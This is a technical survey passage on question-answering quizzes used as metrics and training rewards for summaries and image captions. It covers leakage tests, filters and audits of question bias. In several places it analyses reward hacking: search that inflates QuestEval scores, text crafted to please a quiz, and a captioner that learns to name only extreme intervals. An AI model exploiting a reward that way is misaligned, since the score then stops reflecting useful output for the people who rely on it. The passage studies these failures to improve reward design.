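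On test data, QAFactEval scored 77.8 percent and QuestEval scored 68.2. The best simple entailment metric, which uses a model to judge whether the source implies each summary sentence, scored 75.7, so much of QAFactEval's gain over QuestEval could be achieved without asking questions. QAFactEval's Pearson correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.29 to 0.68 across six sets of summaries, so a single reported correlation is a poor guide to how a quiz metric will perform on a new kind of text.

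### Good totals, misplaced errors

A metric can give a false summary a low score and still misidentify which part is false. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, tested QuestEval and QAFactEval on summaries in which people had marked the errors. Both metrics often judged whole summaries well, but on all three datasets they were worse at locating the errors than a trivial baseline that marks a word as false if it doesn't appear in the article.

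One of their examples shows why. A summary correctly reports that someone collects matchbox labels, but adds "for the past 15 years", which isn't in the article. To check the phrase "matchbox labels", the metric generates the question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" A good reader replies that the question is unanswerable, because the article doesn't mention anything collected for 15 years. The metric then marks "matchbox labels" as an error.

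QAFactEval's questions are especially likely to include unsupported details because they are long and copy much of the summary. In one set of XSum summaries with errors, 93 percent of its questions included at least one such detail. Short questions can be too vague. If an article reports heavy rain in several counties and the summary mentions only Cambridgeshire, the answer to "Where was there heavy rain?" can be a different county, which makes a true statement look false.

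Kamoi and colleagues had people write 2,186 questions of varying length for 150 summaries, and no length solved the problem. Choosing the best question for each detail helped, but that requires knowing in advance where the errors are.

This may be tolerable for evaluation, since the summary does contain an error, but it is worse for training. Suppose a sentence contains one true detail and two false ones, and every question about a detail repeats the other two. All three questions fail. If the policy corrects one false detail, all three still fail, because two questions repeat the remaining error and the third asks about it. The score stays at zero until the policy corrects both. Coverage quizzes avoid this particular flaw because their questions come from the source and can't repeat the text's errors.

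### Language models as question writers and readers

Later metrics replace the specialized models with general language models. *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has one model write 6 to 12 questions about a document, answer them from the summary and report which ones it can't answer. A separate set of questions from the summary tests consistency. The paper compares the scores with human ratings on seven datasets of news, scientific papers, government reports, Reddit posts and patents.

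With a 32-billion-parameter model, the Kendall correlation between quiz scores and human judgments of coverage was 0.50 on SummEval, 0.52 on government reports and 0.74 on patents, but 0.26 on Reddit posts. For consistency, the correlation reached 0.68 on SummEval. On the summaries Wang and colleagues used for QAGS, the consistency correlation was at most 0.31 for CNN and Daily Mail articles and 0.20 for XSum.

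The gap probably arises, again, because ranking systems is different from ranking single summaries. The main SummEval coefficients appear to come from ranking systems, since they are all multiples of 1/120 and 16 systems form 120 pairs. Each QAGS dataset has summaries from only one system, so the metric had to rank individual summaries. The patent figure is based on 30 patents and at most six systems. Ranking single summaries is clearly still a problem, even with better models.

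Nguyen and colleagues also compared their metric with older ones. QuestEval did badly on long documents, with a coverage correlation of −0.36 on government reports. They report a coverage correlation of exactly 0.000 for QAEval on SummEval, which looks more like a failed run than a poor metric, since QAEval's own evaluation found a Kendall correlation of 0.77 across systems on that dataset.

Three people checked a sample of the questions. They judged that 92 percent asked for key information and that 98 percent could be answered from the document, directly or by inference. But they found that only 60 percent of the question sets covered everything a summary should address, so a quiz can miss an important part of the document even when each question is sensible.

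Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025), in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write and answer yes-or-no questions about summaries of BBC articles. To check this evaluator, they compared its answers from the summary with the answer key it wrote with the questions. This catches malformed questions and occasional misreadings, but it measures only whether the model's answers are consistent with each other, so it misses cases where the model makes the same mistake about a summary twice.

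### When the text is chosen to raise the score

All the correlations above describe texts that already existed when the researchers applied the metric. An invented example shows that they provide little evidence about a text written to raise the score.

Suppose people rate four equal groups of summaries, 100 in total, at 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 5, and the groups' quiz scores are 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. The Pearson correlation is exactly 1. Then someone adds a string of unconnected names, dates and figures written for the quiz. The reader answers 95 percent of the questions from it, and people rate it 1. The correlation across all 101 texts is still 0.85, which would be an outstanding result for a metric. But the added text has the highest quiz score and the lowest human rating, and a policy trained on the quiz score will move toward it if it can find it.

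A correlation summarizes the whole collection, but training pushes the policy toward the highest scores. A good correlation gives some reason to expect early training to help, as long as the policy still writes much like the systems in the study. It gives much less reason to trust the score once the policy has learned a style that none of those systems used.

In *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) optimized summaries for QuestEval without training a model. They built each summary by picking sentences from the article one at a time, always taking the one that raised the score most. These summaries had the highest QuestEval scores in both datasets they used. In one dataset, which had 25 other systems, the same summaries were among the worst on ROUGE-2, which measures word pairs shared with reference summaries.

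They argue more broadly that any metric which needs only the source and the text, and no human reference, is a kind of text generator, because one can search for the text it scores highest. Other systems then earn high scores partly by resembling that text. To test this, they measured how similar each system's summaries were to the ones they had optimized for QuestEval. This similarity correlated with the system's QuestEval score at 0.88 on average. A summary can lose points for differing from the one the metric scores highest, even if it is better.

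They also found that nearly all the systems outscored the human-written references on QuestEval. They suspect that its question weights favor machine writing because they were learned from the same dataset as many of the systems. The low human scores may be partly deserved, though, because journalists add things they know that aren't in the article. Gilhuly and Shahzad found the human summaries of BBC articles less consistent with the articles than the machine-written ones, and an earlier manual review of the BBC dataset found that 37 percent of the English summaries contained information that wasn't in the article.

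The larger weakness of the experiment is that nobody rated the optimized summaries. Deutsch and colleagues used ROUGE-2 instead, which the 2019 comparison showed to be a poor substitute for human ratings. They acknowledge this and explain that a fair comparison would have required new ratings for the other systems too, which would have been too expensive. Their result shows that a simple search can push QuestEval scores far above their normal range and that ROUGE-2 did not show a matching improvement. It is still unknown how much worse the summaries were for human readers.

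The human ratings that support LongSumEval's metric also cover only the summaries before rewriting. Nguyen and colleagues use the unanswered questions as instructions for rewriting a summary, which is more direct than CapRL's training, where the policy is never given the questions. After rewriting, average coverage on patents, measured with the same metric, rose from 0.55 to 0.77. On scientific papers, coverage rose from 0.53 to 0.59, while the metric's own consistency score fell from 0.78 to 0.73.

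## Tests that withhold the text from the reader

Withholding the text tests more directly whether a reader's answers come from it, which agreement with human ratings doesn't show. Evaluators ask the same questions in the same format without the text, then compare the reader's accuracy, called closed-book accuracy, with that of blind guessing.

The chance level depends on how many options each question has. A quiz with 30 percent yes-or-no questions and 70 percent four-option questions has a chance level of 32.5 percent, and a reader that always answers "yes" to the yes-or-no questions will beat that if most of their keyed answers are "yes". Scores on small quizzes are also noisy. On 100 four-option questions, blind guessing usually gives between 16 and 34 percent, so a closed-book score of 30 percent is no evidence of leakage, though it would be on 1,000 questions.

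Researchers can leave the text out, supply an empty one, or substitute a text about a different source. Leaving it out is simplest, but it changes the task, because a model with no document in its prompt may treat the question as general knowledge. Substituting a text keeps the prompt realistic but can mislead the reader. If the substitute caption describes a green frisbee, the reader will pick "green" even if it would have correctly guessed "red" without a caption, so the estimate of leakage is too low.

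### Exams and machine-reading datasets

Test researchers withheld the text from people before anyone withheld it from models. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* (1990), Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues gave college students reading questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, without the passages. The students scored well above chance. Those with higher verbal SAT scores did better, and questions that were hard on the real exam tended to be hard without the passages too. The researchers concluded that the reading task substantially measures factors unrelated to reading comprehension.

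Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, defended the exam. SAT questions come in sets, and people guess more of them correctly when they see more of the set, since each question gives clues to the missing passage. Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, likewise found that students chose answers that fitted the other questions and worked out the theme of the passage. Answering this way takes verbal skill, so a verbal test that allows it isn't obviously flawed. Katz's group replied in *The SAT Reading Task in Question* that scores with and without the passages were highly correlated. That correlation doesn't show that the two tasks require the same skills, because people with strong verbal skills would probably do well on both anyway.

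The drop in accuracy without the passages is more informative than the correlation. Education Week (1994) reported that Powers and Wilson gave questions from the revised SAT to 350 high school juniors without the passages and compared them with 10,000 students who had taken the full test in a trial. The juniors did better than chance but worse than the students who had read the passages, by as much as 21 percentage points on some questions. Differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap. A later study of the revised exam, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, judged more than 60 percent of the questions flawed.

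Freedle and Kostin's defense doesn't apply to a quiz reward, which is supposed to measure the text and not the reader's verbal skill, so points that a reader earns by comparing questions are leakage. CapRL's reader can't compare questions because it answers each one independently, but a reader that receives the whole quiz in one prompt can. A closed-book test therefore has to present the questions the same way the training run does.

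In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) replaced the passages in machine-reading datasets with random material, so that only the question could help, and then trained models on the altered data. Where a model had to pick its answer out of the passage, they scattered the candidate answers through gibberish.

| Dataset | Score with the passage | Score with the question only |
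|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing names (10 candidates) | 74.9 | 50.6 |
| Who-did-What, missing names (3.5 candidates on average) | 67.0 | 41.8 |
| CNN, missing names, with codes in place of all names | 77.8 | 25.6 |
| SQuAD, answers are phrases from the passage | 79.1 | 4.0 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, except those for SQuAD, which measure word overlap with the right answer. On the version of the Children's Book Test with missing verbs, one model did better without the story (55.7 percent) than with it (52.5 percent). Kaushik and Lipton suspect that models did well on Who-did-What by memorizing facts about particular people. The CNN dataset prevents this by replacing names with codes. SQuAD has no short list of options to guess from.

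These scores come from models trained on the questions alone, so they include any pattern the models could learn from the questions. That is the right test for a reader that learns during training, like Arumae and Liu's. For a fixed reader like CapRL's, the relevant score is how well that particular model answers from the questions alone, without further training.

The answer options can also give away the right answer. *STARC* (2020) tested the language model RoBERTa on RACE, a dataset of multiple-choice exam questions. The model chose the right answer nearly half the time without the passage, and 40 percent of the time with neither the passage nor the question. Chance is 25 percent with four options, so the options alone accounted for roughly two-thirds of the model's advantage over chance when it lacked the passage. Accuracy fell to 34.7 percent on a dataset whose wrong options followed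 a stricter design. Captioning quizzes have the same weakness. In developing LineupRL, Zhang and colleagues rejected one way of choosing the wrong options because accuracy without the caption was 72.5 percent.

### CapRL's filter

CapRL's filter applies the closed-book test before training, keeping only questions that a model gets right with the image and wrong without it. Xing and colleagues sample four answers in each condition but don't state the cutoff for the two accuracies, although the choice of cutoff makes a large difference.

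Suppose the model has a probability $p$ of guessing the answer without the image, and the filter keeps a question only if the model answers wrongly on all $n$ attempts. If the attempts are independent, the question survives with probability $(1-p)^n$. A leaky question that the model guesses half the time survives one attempt with probability 0.5 and four attempts with probability 0.06. But four attempts also discard about 68 percent of sound four-option questions, because the model guesses some of them correctly by chance. A more lenient rule keeps more of the sound questions and more of the leaky ones.

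| Rule for answers without the image | Sound questions kept | Leaky questions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong once out of once | 75% | 50% |
| Wrong four times out of four | 32% | 6% |
| Wrong at least three times out of four | 74% | 31% |
| Wrong at least seven times out of ten | 78% | 17% |

More attempts help on both counts but require more computing. If sound questions are discarded at random, losing them mostly just adds work, since the question writer can produce more.

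The losses are often not random, though, because a model may choose the same answer whatever the order of the options. Asked about the color of a shirt it can't see, it might choose "blue" all four times. The filter then drops the question if the shirt is blue and keeps it if the shirt is red. The remaining questions therefore tend to be about facts the model wouldn't guess. Facts it would guess already earned little reward in the algebra above, and this filter reduces that reward to zero.

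The filter doesn't bring closed-book accuracy down to zero either. Suppose half the questions in a pool are sound and half are leaky, with an average closed-book accuracy of 37.5 percent. If the filter keeps only questions answered wrong on all four attempts, about 16 percent of the surviving questions are leaky, and a fresh test would give a closed-book accuracy of 29 percent. The original four attempts can't be used for this estimate, because the filter kept only questions that those attempts got wrong.

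CapRL's filter can also miss questions that the reader can answer without a caption, because the filter and the reader are different models. The filter is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which accepts images, and the reader is the text-only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They belong to the same family and presumably share much of their knowledge, but not all of it. Suppose an infographic about Olympic athletes leads to a question about Michael Phelps's sport. If the reader has learned that Phelps is a swimmer and the filter hasn't, the question stays in the quiz and every caption gets the point. Testing the surviving questions on the reader with an empty caption would find these cases and take little compute.

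The rule also requires the filter model to answer correctly when given the image. CapRL then trains this same model as its captioner, so most training questions are ones the captioner could already answer if asked directly. The reward can teach it to mention what it sees, but gives it little incentive to improve its perception. Xing and colleagues similarly describe the gains as the model learning to organize what it already knows into a full caption.

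### Choosing a reader that abstains

*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing captions, with 33,027 questions about 657 images. Its filter has Qwen2.5-72B answer each question ten times without the image and discards the question if accuracy is more than slightly above chance. The same model later reads the captions, which avoids CapRL's mismatch between filter and reader. The mismatch would return if users chose a different model to read the captions, as the paper invites them to do.

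Qwen2.5-72B was chosen after a comparison with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of DeepSeek-R1 on speed, accuracy, consistency between runs, and "faithfulness". In the faithfulness test, each model was given questions without a caption and scored on how often it chose "Cannot answer from the caption". Qwen2.5-72B did so 92.61 percent of the time. GPT-5 did slightly better but was about a hundred times slower than Qwen2.5-72B, which could answer 21 questions a second.

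This version of the test is easy because a missing caption is an obvious cue to abstain. A model is more likely to guess what a countertop is made of when the caption describes the kitchen but doesn't mention the countertop. The test was probably easier still for the Qwen model, because the filter had already removed questions that model could answer from memory.

CaptionQA also gives the reader $1/K + 0.05$ points for abstaining on a question with $K$ options, or 0.30 with four options. A caption with no useful information would therefore score about 0.30. When captions were very short, the reader abstained on 73.7 percent of the perception questions about robotics scenes. If those questions all had four options, the abstentions alone would add about 0.22 to the score.

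As a training signal, this rule would also usefully discourage unlikely guesses. In the earlier example, where abstaining earns nothing, almost any guess by the policy is worth stating. If abstaining earns 0.30 and the other values stay the same, the policy gains from a guess only when it has more than a 28 percent chance of being right. Yes-or-no questions don't have the abstention option, so the reader can still get half of them right by luck.

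Yang, Liu and colleagues accept that some correct answers will come from the reader's prior knowledge. They argue that many captions now go straight to language models, so the useful measure is whether the caption and the reader succeed together. This is reasonable for choosing a captioner to work with a particular reader, but less convincing as a measure of the caption itself, because the same caption would score higher with a reader that knew more.

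### Stronger readers and instructions to use only the text

Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) show in *REPLIQA* how much more a larger model knows. They asked models questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset with supporting Wikipedia articles, but withheld the articles. They measured recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the response. Recall was 61.0 percent for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, 86.4 percent for the 70-billion-parameter version, and 93.0 percent for GPT-4o. With the articles, GPT-4o's recall was lower, at 86.8 percent.

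Those are 2024 models, and the text could already add almost nothing to the accuracy of the strongest. Upgrading the reader to reduce its mistakes may therefore also increase leakage, raising both $a$ and $b$ in the earlier algebra.

The policy can rely on memory too. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 summarize 25 classic books, once from memory and once from the full text. The same two models then judged which summaries were more complete. The full-text summaries won on average, but those from memory often won for *Ulysses* and sometimes for *The Count of Monte Cristo*. For *The Divine Comedy*, some of Gemini's full-text summaries were incomplete. A summary written from memory could do well on a quiz about a famous book, so a good score wouldn't show that the policy had learned to read its source. Withholding the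 source from the policy would be a useful second control.

Instructing a reader to use only the text helps, but it is unclear how much. Fu and colleagues instructed the models in their full-text condition not to use prior knowledge, but didn't measure whether they complied. CaptionQA's 92.61 percent suggests that a suitable reader usually abstains when it has no text. In RepLiQA, about a fifth of the questions have no answer in the document, and models were instructed to reply "UNANSWERABLE" in such cases. Every model in that comparison abstained more often with the document than without it. A closed-book test may therefore exaggerate how often a reader relies on memory when it has the text.

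An instruction to rely only on a document is hardest to follow when the document contradicts what the model knows. *LV-Eval* (Yuan, Ning and colleagues, 2024) reports that some models given this instruction noticed altered facts in a document and insisted on the real-world answer.

### What the remedies cost

Subtracting closed-book accuracy is the remedy that takes the least compute. Closed-book accuracy doesn't depend on the text, so it needs to be measured only once per question. But subtraction overcorrects, because it also removes credit for facts that the text states and the reader would have guessed. In the earlier example it gives 0.20, half the true coverage.

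During training, subtracting each question's closed-book accuracy would cancel out within each group if every caption were tested on the same questions. But CapRL draws questions separately for each caption, so one caption can score higher just because its questions were easier. The subtraction would remove some of that luck.

Altering the facts in a test makes a model's memorized knowledge less useful for answering it. For LV-Eval, a benchmark of long documents, annotators replaced names and phrases throughout the questions, answers and documents. On one set of questions drawn largely from Wikipedia, the replacements cut the closed-book score, measured without the documents, from 16.11 to 6.06 for Yi-6B and from 12.24 to 4.96 for ChatGLM3-6B. Yi-6B scored only 23.55 when given the shortest version of the altered documents, so its original closed-book score was large by comparison.

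Altering documents is slow because annotators have to check each one for contradictions. One set of 124 questions needed 232 replacement rules. If the reader still answers with the real-world fact instead of the altered one, the policy loses a point for an accurate summary. Yuan and colleagues also warn that training on the altered material could teach models falsehoods. This is a greater concern for a reward than for a benchmark, because the policy has to train on the altered sources.

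A more thorough option is to write new sources about people, places and events that don't exist. The RepLiQA dataset contains 17,954 such documents, each about 1,000 words long with five questions. Without the documents, GPT-4o's recall was 8.6 percent on RepLiQA, compared with 93.0 percent on TriviaQA. The larger Llama 3 model had slightly lower recall than the smaller one, 16.8 versus 19.4 percent, so extra knowledge didn't help.

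A model can still make sensible guesses about invented documents. One question asks what a fictional Dr. Moreno said about lack of sleep and mental health, and GPT-3.5 correctly guessed that it raises the risk of depression and anxiety. The documents are also expensive. Each took 60 to 90 minutes to write and annotate and cost 620 rupees in pay, or about 11 million rupees for the whole collection. Monteiro and colleagues released them in batches to delay their use in training, but the last batch was due in June 2025, so a more recent model may have been trained on all of them.

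Designers could instead give credit only when the reader quotes words that support its answer. It is easy to check that the quotation occurs in the text, but checking that it supports the answer usually takes another model, which brings back some of the weaknesses of a judge reward. RepLiQA supplies a supporting paragraph for each answer, but that paragraph comes from the source, and a good summary will have reworded it.

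A reader that already knows the answer can still find a loosely related sentence to quote. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, models have recovered claim labels without seeing the supporting text, so they don't always need the evidence. Deleting the quoted sentence and asking again would expose some of these cases, but the reader might give the same answer because the text states the fact twice. This check would also require a second reading for every pairing of question and text, whereas a closed-book test is needed only once per question.

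## Audits of what the questions ask

A question can pass a closed-book test and still ask about something unimportant. In the earlier algebra, the reward for stating a fact is $w(a-b)$, where $w$ is the probability that a question about it comes up. Withholding the text measures $b$, but learning about $w$ requires reading the questions and counting what they ask about.

### How each format sets the weights

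The earliest reward questions came from blanks in human-written summaries. Arumae and Liu tried two versions in 2018, each with one question per sentence. In the first, they blanked out a name, chosen at random if the sentence had several. In the second, they blanked out the root word, which is often the main verb and on which the rest of the sentence depends grammatically. They point out that the trained model's summaries would omit the content of any sentence without a question. If a human-written summary had too few sentences, they repeated the questions from its first sentences, assuming those mattered most.

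A journalist therefore chose the facts, and a rule determined which words in each sentence became answers. One example is "The first vials of an Ebola vaccine should land in Liberia Friday", with blanks for "Ebola", "land" and "Liberia" but not for "Friday". The opening of the article mentions a flight to West Africa due to "arrive" on Friday, so a summary extracted from it contains neither "land" nor "Liberia", and the reader has to infer both. "Ebola" is easy to guess from "an ____ vaccine" and "Liberia".

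When questions are free-form, no grammatical rule sets the weights, so they depend on the question writer's habits and instructions. Xing and colleagues asked CapRL's question writer for challenging questions and provided two samples, but didn't say which parts of an image matter. Each sample asks for a single fact, the first for the color of a kayak and the second for the most accurate method in a table of results. The answer to the second is "Ours", which a model could guess without seeing the table, since researchers usually report that their own method did best.

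A multiple-choice question also needs one defensible answer and several plausible wrong ones. This requirement suits questions about colors and counts better than questions about the mood of a photograph or the reason an event matters.

### The LineupRL audit

Zhang and colleagues checked a complete set of reward questions against the underlying data. For the CapRL-style comparison run in LineupRL, they showed time-series charts to a vision model, qwen-vl-max, and had it write ten four-option questions about each. This produced 95,329 questions about 9,985 charts. A second model, Qwen3.6-27B, then used software tools to calculate highs, lows, segment averages and other measurements from the raw values, and code compared the results with the answer key.

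| Result of the check | Share of questions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Original key correct | 27.9% | 26,570 |
| Key needed correcting | 21.5% | about 20,500 |
| Ambiguous, not computable or wrong | 50.6% | about 48,200 |

Even for the questions in the first two rows, the answer the vision model marked as correct was right only 56 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues give no error rate for the checker, so these figures are approximate.

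Wrong answer keys do more harm than useless questions. If the key puts a peak in the wrong place, a caption with the same mistake scores higher on that question than an accurate one. CapRL's filter catches only some of these errors, because a mistake passes if the question writer and the filter model both make it. The error rate is probably much lower for photographs, though, since Zhang and colleagues say that it is far harder for a model to write questions about a time series than about a natural image.

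The correct questions also varied little. In 99.4 percent of them, the four options were time intervals, and most only required finding the interval with the highest or lowest point.

Part of this skew came from the design. The charts had no labels on individual points, so Zhang and colleagues told the model not to ask for exact values. They also told it to write any option about a position as a plain time index or interval. But they had asked for questions on ten aspects of each curve, including its overall trend, and for single time points as options when a question was about the exact peak. Hardly any such questions remained. The check may have contributed, because it's easier to write code that locates a maximum than code that tests whether a curve is "mostly flat". Zhang and colleagues don't report the mix of questions before the check, so it's unclear how much of the skew came from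 the question writer and how much from the check.

In one of their charts, for example, the series starts at about 68, falls to about 16 at step 6 and recovers to about 30. If the question is which interval contains the lowest value, and the options are steps 0–2, 3–4, 5–7 and 8–11, the caption "The lowest point is around step 6" earns the point. Adding that the value fell from 68 to 16 earns nothing more, and the same caption would also earn the point if the series had only dipped from 68 to 67 at step 6.

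Values can help indirectly, since a reader that knows the value at every step can find the minimum itself, but naming the interval is shorter and leaves less room for error. The captioner trained on these questions described this chart with 21 time positions and no values, although it was instructed to say what values the series takes.

After dropping charts with fewer than two remaining questions, Zhang and colleagues had 23,436 questions for 7,243 training charts, about three per chart instead of ten. A policy can cover most of these questions by always naming the intervals with the highest and lowest points.

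### Questions written by models and by people

Language models also tend toward certain types of question when the prompt doesn't restrict the subject. In *Can LLMs Ask Good Questions?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had four models each write 1,024 questions about 256 Wikipedia passages, with a prompt that asked only for self-contained questions. GPT-4o sorted these questions, and those from two human-written datasets, by type. The table shows the percentage of questions of each type, with the lowest and highest figures among the four models.

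| Type of question | TriviaQA (people) | HotpotQA (people) | Four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did or made something | 34.2 | 39.7 | 9.3–14.8 |
| A specific fact or figure | 10.5 | 9.5 | 18.3–30.5 |
| A description or explanation | 3.0 | 1.5 | 27.1–44.7 |
| The outcome of an event | 0.2 | 0.8 | 9.6–14.1 |
| A comparison of two things | 0.1 | 6.7 | 0.8–1.0 |

The human-written questions aren't a neutral standard. Trivia enthusiasts wrote the TriviaQA questions before anyone looked for supporting passages, and crowd workers wrote the HotpotQA questions from several paragraphs at once. Neither group was trying to cover what a person should learn from one passage. For that purpose, the models' tendency to ask for explanations could be an advantage.

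But explanations are hard to grade. The models' questions generally need longer answers. One of the paper's examples asks about the significance of the gold dollars minted at Dahlonega in 1860. With the passage, the model answered that only 1,566 were made, and without it, that they were among the last coins minted there before the Civil War. The grader gave both answers five out of five. A multiple-choice quiz avoids this problem by fixing one answer, but it also gives the question writer a reason to prefer simple facts.

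The models spread their questions fairly evenly over each passage. The course provider DAIR.AI says in its summary *Can LLMs Design Good Questions?* that the human questions tended to concentrate on the beginning. Even coverage is good for a caption that should describe the whole image. It is less clearly good for a news summary, because reporters put the most important facts first, and evenly spread questions give the background in the last paragraph as much weight as the event itself.

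Most model-written questions also seem to be answerable from a small part of the source. *Investigating Answerability of LLMs for Long-Form Question Answering* (2023) had ChatGPT write questions and then judge how much of the passage each one required. ChatGPT judged that 79.3 percent needed less than a paragraph, compared with 75.7 percent when it wrote the questions from a summary of the passage. These are one old model's judgments of its own questions, but a quiz made of such questions would reward a text for listing separate facts and give little credit for connecting them.

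#### Difficulty

A correct question can still be too easy. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to recreate DROP and CondaQA, two reading tests written by people. DROP requires reasoning with numbers, and CondaQA requires working out what follows from a negated statement. For example, a passage says that a fire destroyed nearly all of a man's possessions "with the exception of a guitar and an automobile", and the question is whether he could use his guitar afterwards.

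Few questions from the early prompts met the original guidelines, with the share as low as 25 percent for DROP. The researchers then had the model write eight candidates per passage and filtered them with further model calls. All the DROP questions in a sample of 16 were valid, but only 88.7 percent were valid in a sample of 100. The final validity rate for CondaQA was 72.8 percent.

They also had the model edit passages and questions so that the right answer changed. In a user study, language researchers generally preferred the model's edits to the human ones because they followed the guidelines better. Yet the tested models scored lower on the human versions, and their ranking differed between the two versions. DROP's human-written questions had an advantage in difficulty because their writers could submit only questions that an older model failed to answer. Still, reviewers who check only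 whether questions are valid won't notice that they have become easier, and a reward based on easier questions saturates sooner.

*LLMs in the Classroom* (2025) found the opposite for people. The study randomly replaced an instructor's quiz questions with ChatGPT versions that the instructor had approved. Students averaged 83 percent on the instructor's questions and 74 percent on ChatGPT's. ChatGPT produced an acceptable replacement for only 24 of the 32 questions, and its versions were closer to the textbook's wording. The lower scores may mean that ChatGPT's questions tested more, or that they were less clear or matched the lectures less closely. A question's usefulness in a reward depends on how hard it is for the reader model with and without the text, which neither study measured.

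#### Clues in the options

Wrong options are a common weak point. The instructors in *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) typically had to generate at least 15 multiple-choice questions for a data science course to get five good ones. Some of the rejected questions had wrong options that a student could rule out with little knowledge. Others had ambiguous answers, duplicate options or no correct option, and one was about a concept the model had made up. The instructors didn't review human-written questions the same way, but the earlier result on the RACE exam questions showed that people write weak options too.

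### One question per image

Xing and colleagues found that training with one question per image gave almost the whole gain in benchmark scores, though more questions might seem an obvious way to reduce the skew. They trained captioners on 20,000 images that each had three questions left after filtering, using one, two or three of the questions per image. The average score on five benchmarks rose from 40.6 before training to 48.0 with one question and 48.5 with either two or three.

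Yang and colleagues found much the same with 10,000 videos. Training with one, four and eight questions per video raised the average score from 39.7 to 45.2, 46.5 and 46.5, respectively. The difference was larger on TimeLens-Bench, which tests whether a model can identify when events happen. The score on that benchmark rose from 10.4 before training to 17.0 with one question per video and 19.8 with eight.

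These results are good news about cost, but they say almost nothing about bias. If trainers pick one of an image's three questions at random, a caption's expected score is exactly its average score on all three:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_J] = \tfrac{1}{3}(r_1 + r_2 + r_3),$$

where $r_j$ is the probability that the reader answers question $j$ correctly and $J$ is the question picked. The single score is noisier, but training averages over 20,000 images. The policy can't see which question is coming either, so it has to prepare for the whole range. All three runs used the same question writer and filter, so the range was the same each time. If every question had asked about color, one per image would probably have done about as well as three.

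The benchmarks provide some evidence against an extreme skew, because scores rose by more than seven points on questions that came from other sources. A proper test of bias would keep the number of questions fixed, change who or what writes them, and compare the resulting captions.

Arumae and Liu found a similar result. Their summaries were no better with questions from up to five sentences than with questions from one, and ROUGE-2 scores stayed between 10.8 and 11.2. But their reward also included a separate term for word pairs shared with the human summary, so content that no question covered could still increase the reward.

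### Changing the mix

CapRL++ used Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini-3-Flash to write its questions. Yang and colleagues' captioning ablations vary the amount of data, the number of questions, the number of draws and the length penalty, but keep the same mix of question writers, so they don't test whether mixing writers reduces bias.

Mixing questions from several writers averages how often each type appears, which evens out the writers' differences but keeps the habits they share. In the comparison by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, descriptions and explanations made up 27.1 percent of Llama 3.3's questions and 44.7 percent of DeepSeek-V3's. A pool drawn equally from all four models would have about 35 percent, still more than ten times the share in either human dataset, and only about 1 percent comparisons. A second question writer would not have helped much with LineupRL's ban on exact values either,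 because it would have received the same instructions. Yang and colleagues made a more direct change by requiring a separate category of questions about timing.

Questions from users would tie the weights to what people want to know. The dataset Natural Questions, for example, consists of questions that people typed into Google. Users who haven't seen the source also can't borrow its wording, so their questions should contain fewer clues. But many of these questions will have no answer in a given source, and users won't ask about important facts they don't know to look for, such as a drug interaction that a summary of the drug's leaflet should mention. User questions make sense for part of a quiz, with another method covering important facts that few people ask about.

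Checking answer keys with code works well when the underlying data are available, as with charts and tables. Zhang and colleagues discarded the questions whose keys needed correcting, but using the corrected keys would have raised the usable share from 27.9 to 49.4 percent. Code could also write questions about size, such as whether a series loses more than half its starting value. The study's charts had a few axis labels, so a captioner could read approximate values, which the ban on exact values allowed. Photographs usually have no raw values to check against. Code also cannot confirm that a question was worth asking, even when it can confirm the answer.

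Designers can also sample questions by importance. If a type of question makes up a share $p_t$ of the pool and should make up a share $\tau_t$ of the quiz, they can weight each question of that type by $\tau_t/p_t$. Someone must choose $\tau_t$, and learning the weights instead may not help much, since QuestEval's importance weights barely improved its agreement with experts' relevance ratings.

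It also works only if the pool contains enough questions of the missing kind. In the LineupRL set, about 160 of the correct questions, or 0.6 percent, had options other than four time intervals. To make them half of the quiz, the trainers would have to ask each one about 166 times as often as an interval question. Those 160 questions cover at most 160 of the 9,332 charts that had any correct questions. On every other chart, the policy would still be rewarded only for naming intervals, so the trainers would need to write new questions.

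## Training runs on summaries and agent memory

Training runs test a quiz more directly than audits of its questions do, as long as the quiz is what changed the policy. In the early runs on summaries, something else always contributed to the change. The table compares four of these runs, the last of which is from *Using Question Answering Rewards to Improve Abstractive Summarization* (Gunasekara, Feigenblat and colleagues, 2021).

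| Run | Source of the questions | Reader | Other influences on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arumae and Liu, 2018 | Human summary, one blank per sentence | Learned during training | Word pairs shared with the human summary, fluency, length |
| Arumae and Liu, 2019 | Human summary, up to ten blanks | Learned during training | Words shared with the human summary, fluency, length |
| Scialom and colleagues, 2019 | The article, with names blanked out | BERT, fixed | ROUGE-L, imitation of human summaries |
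| Gunasekara and colleagues, 2021 | Human summary and the policy's own summary | DistilBERT, fixed | Penalty for drifting from the starting model |

### Summarizers from 2018 to 2021

In their 2018 run, Arumae and Liu rewarded the average log-probability that the reader gave to the correct answers. They also gave a bonus for shared word pairs and tried weights between 5 and 8 for it, so reproducing another tenth of the word pairs raised the reward by 0.5 to 0.8. The policy would have had to multiply the reader's probability for every correct answer by 1.6 to 2.2 to gain as much from the questions.

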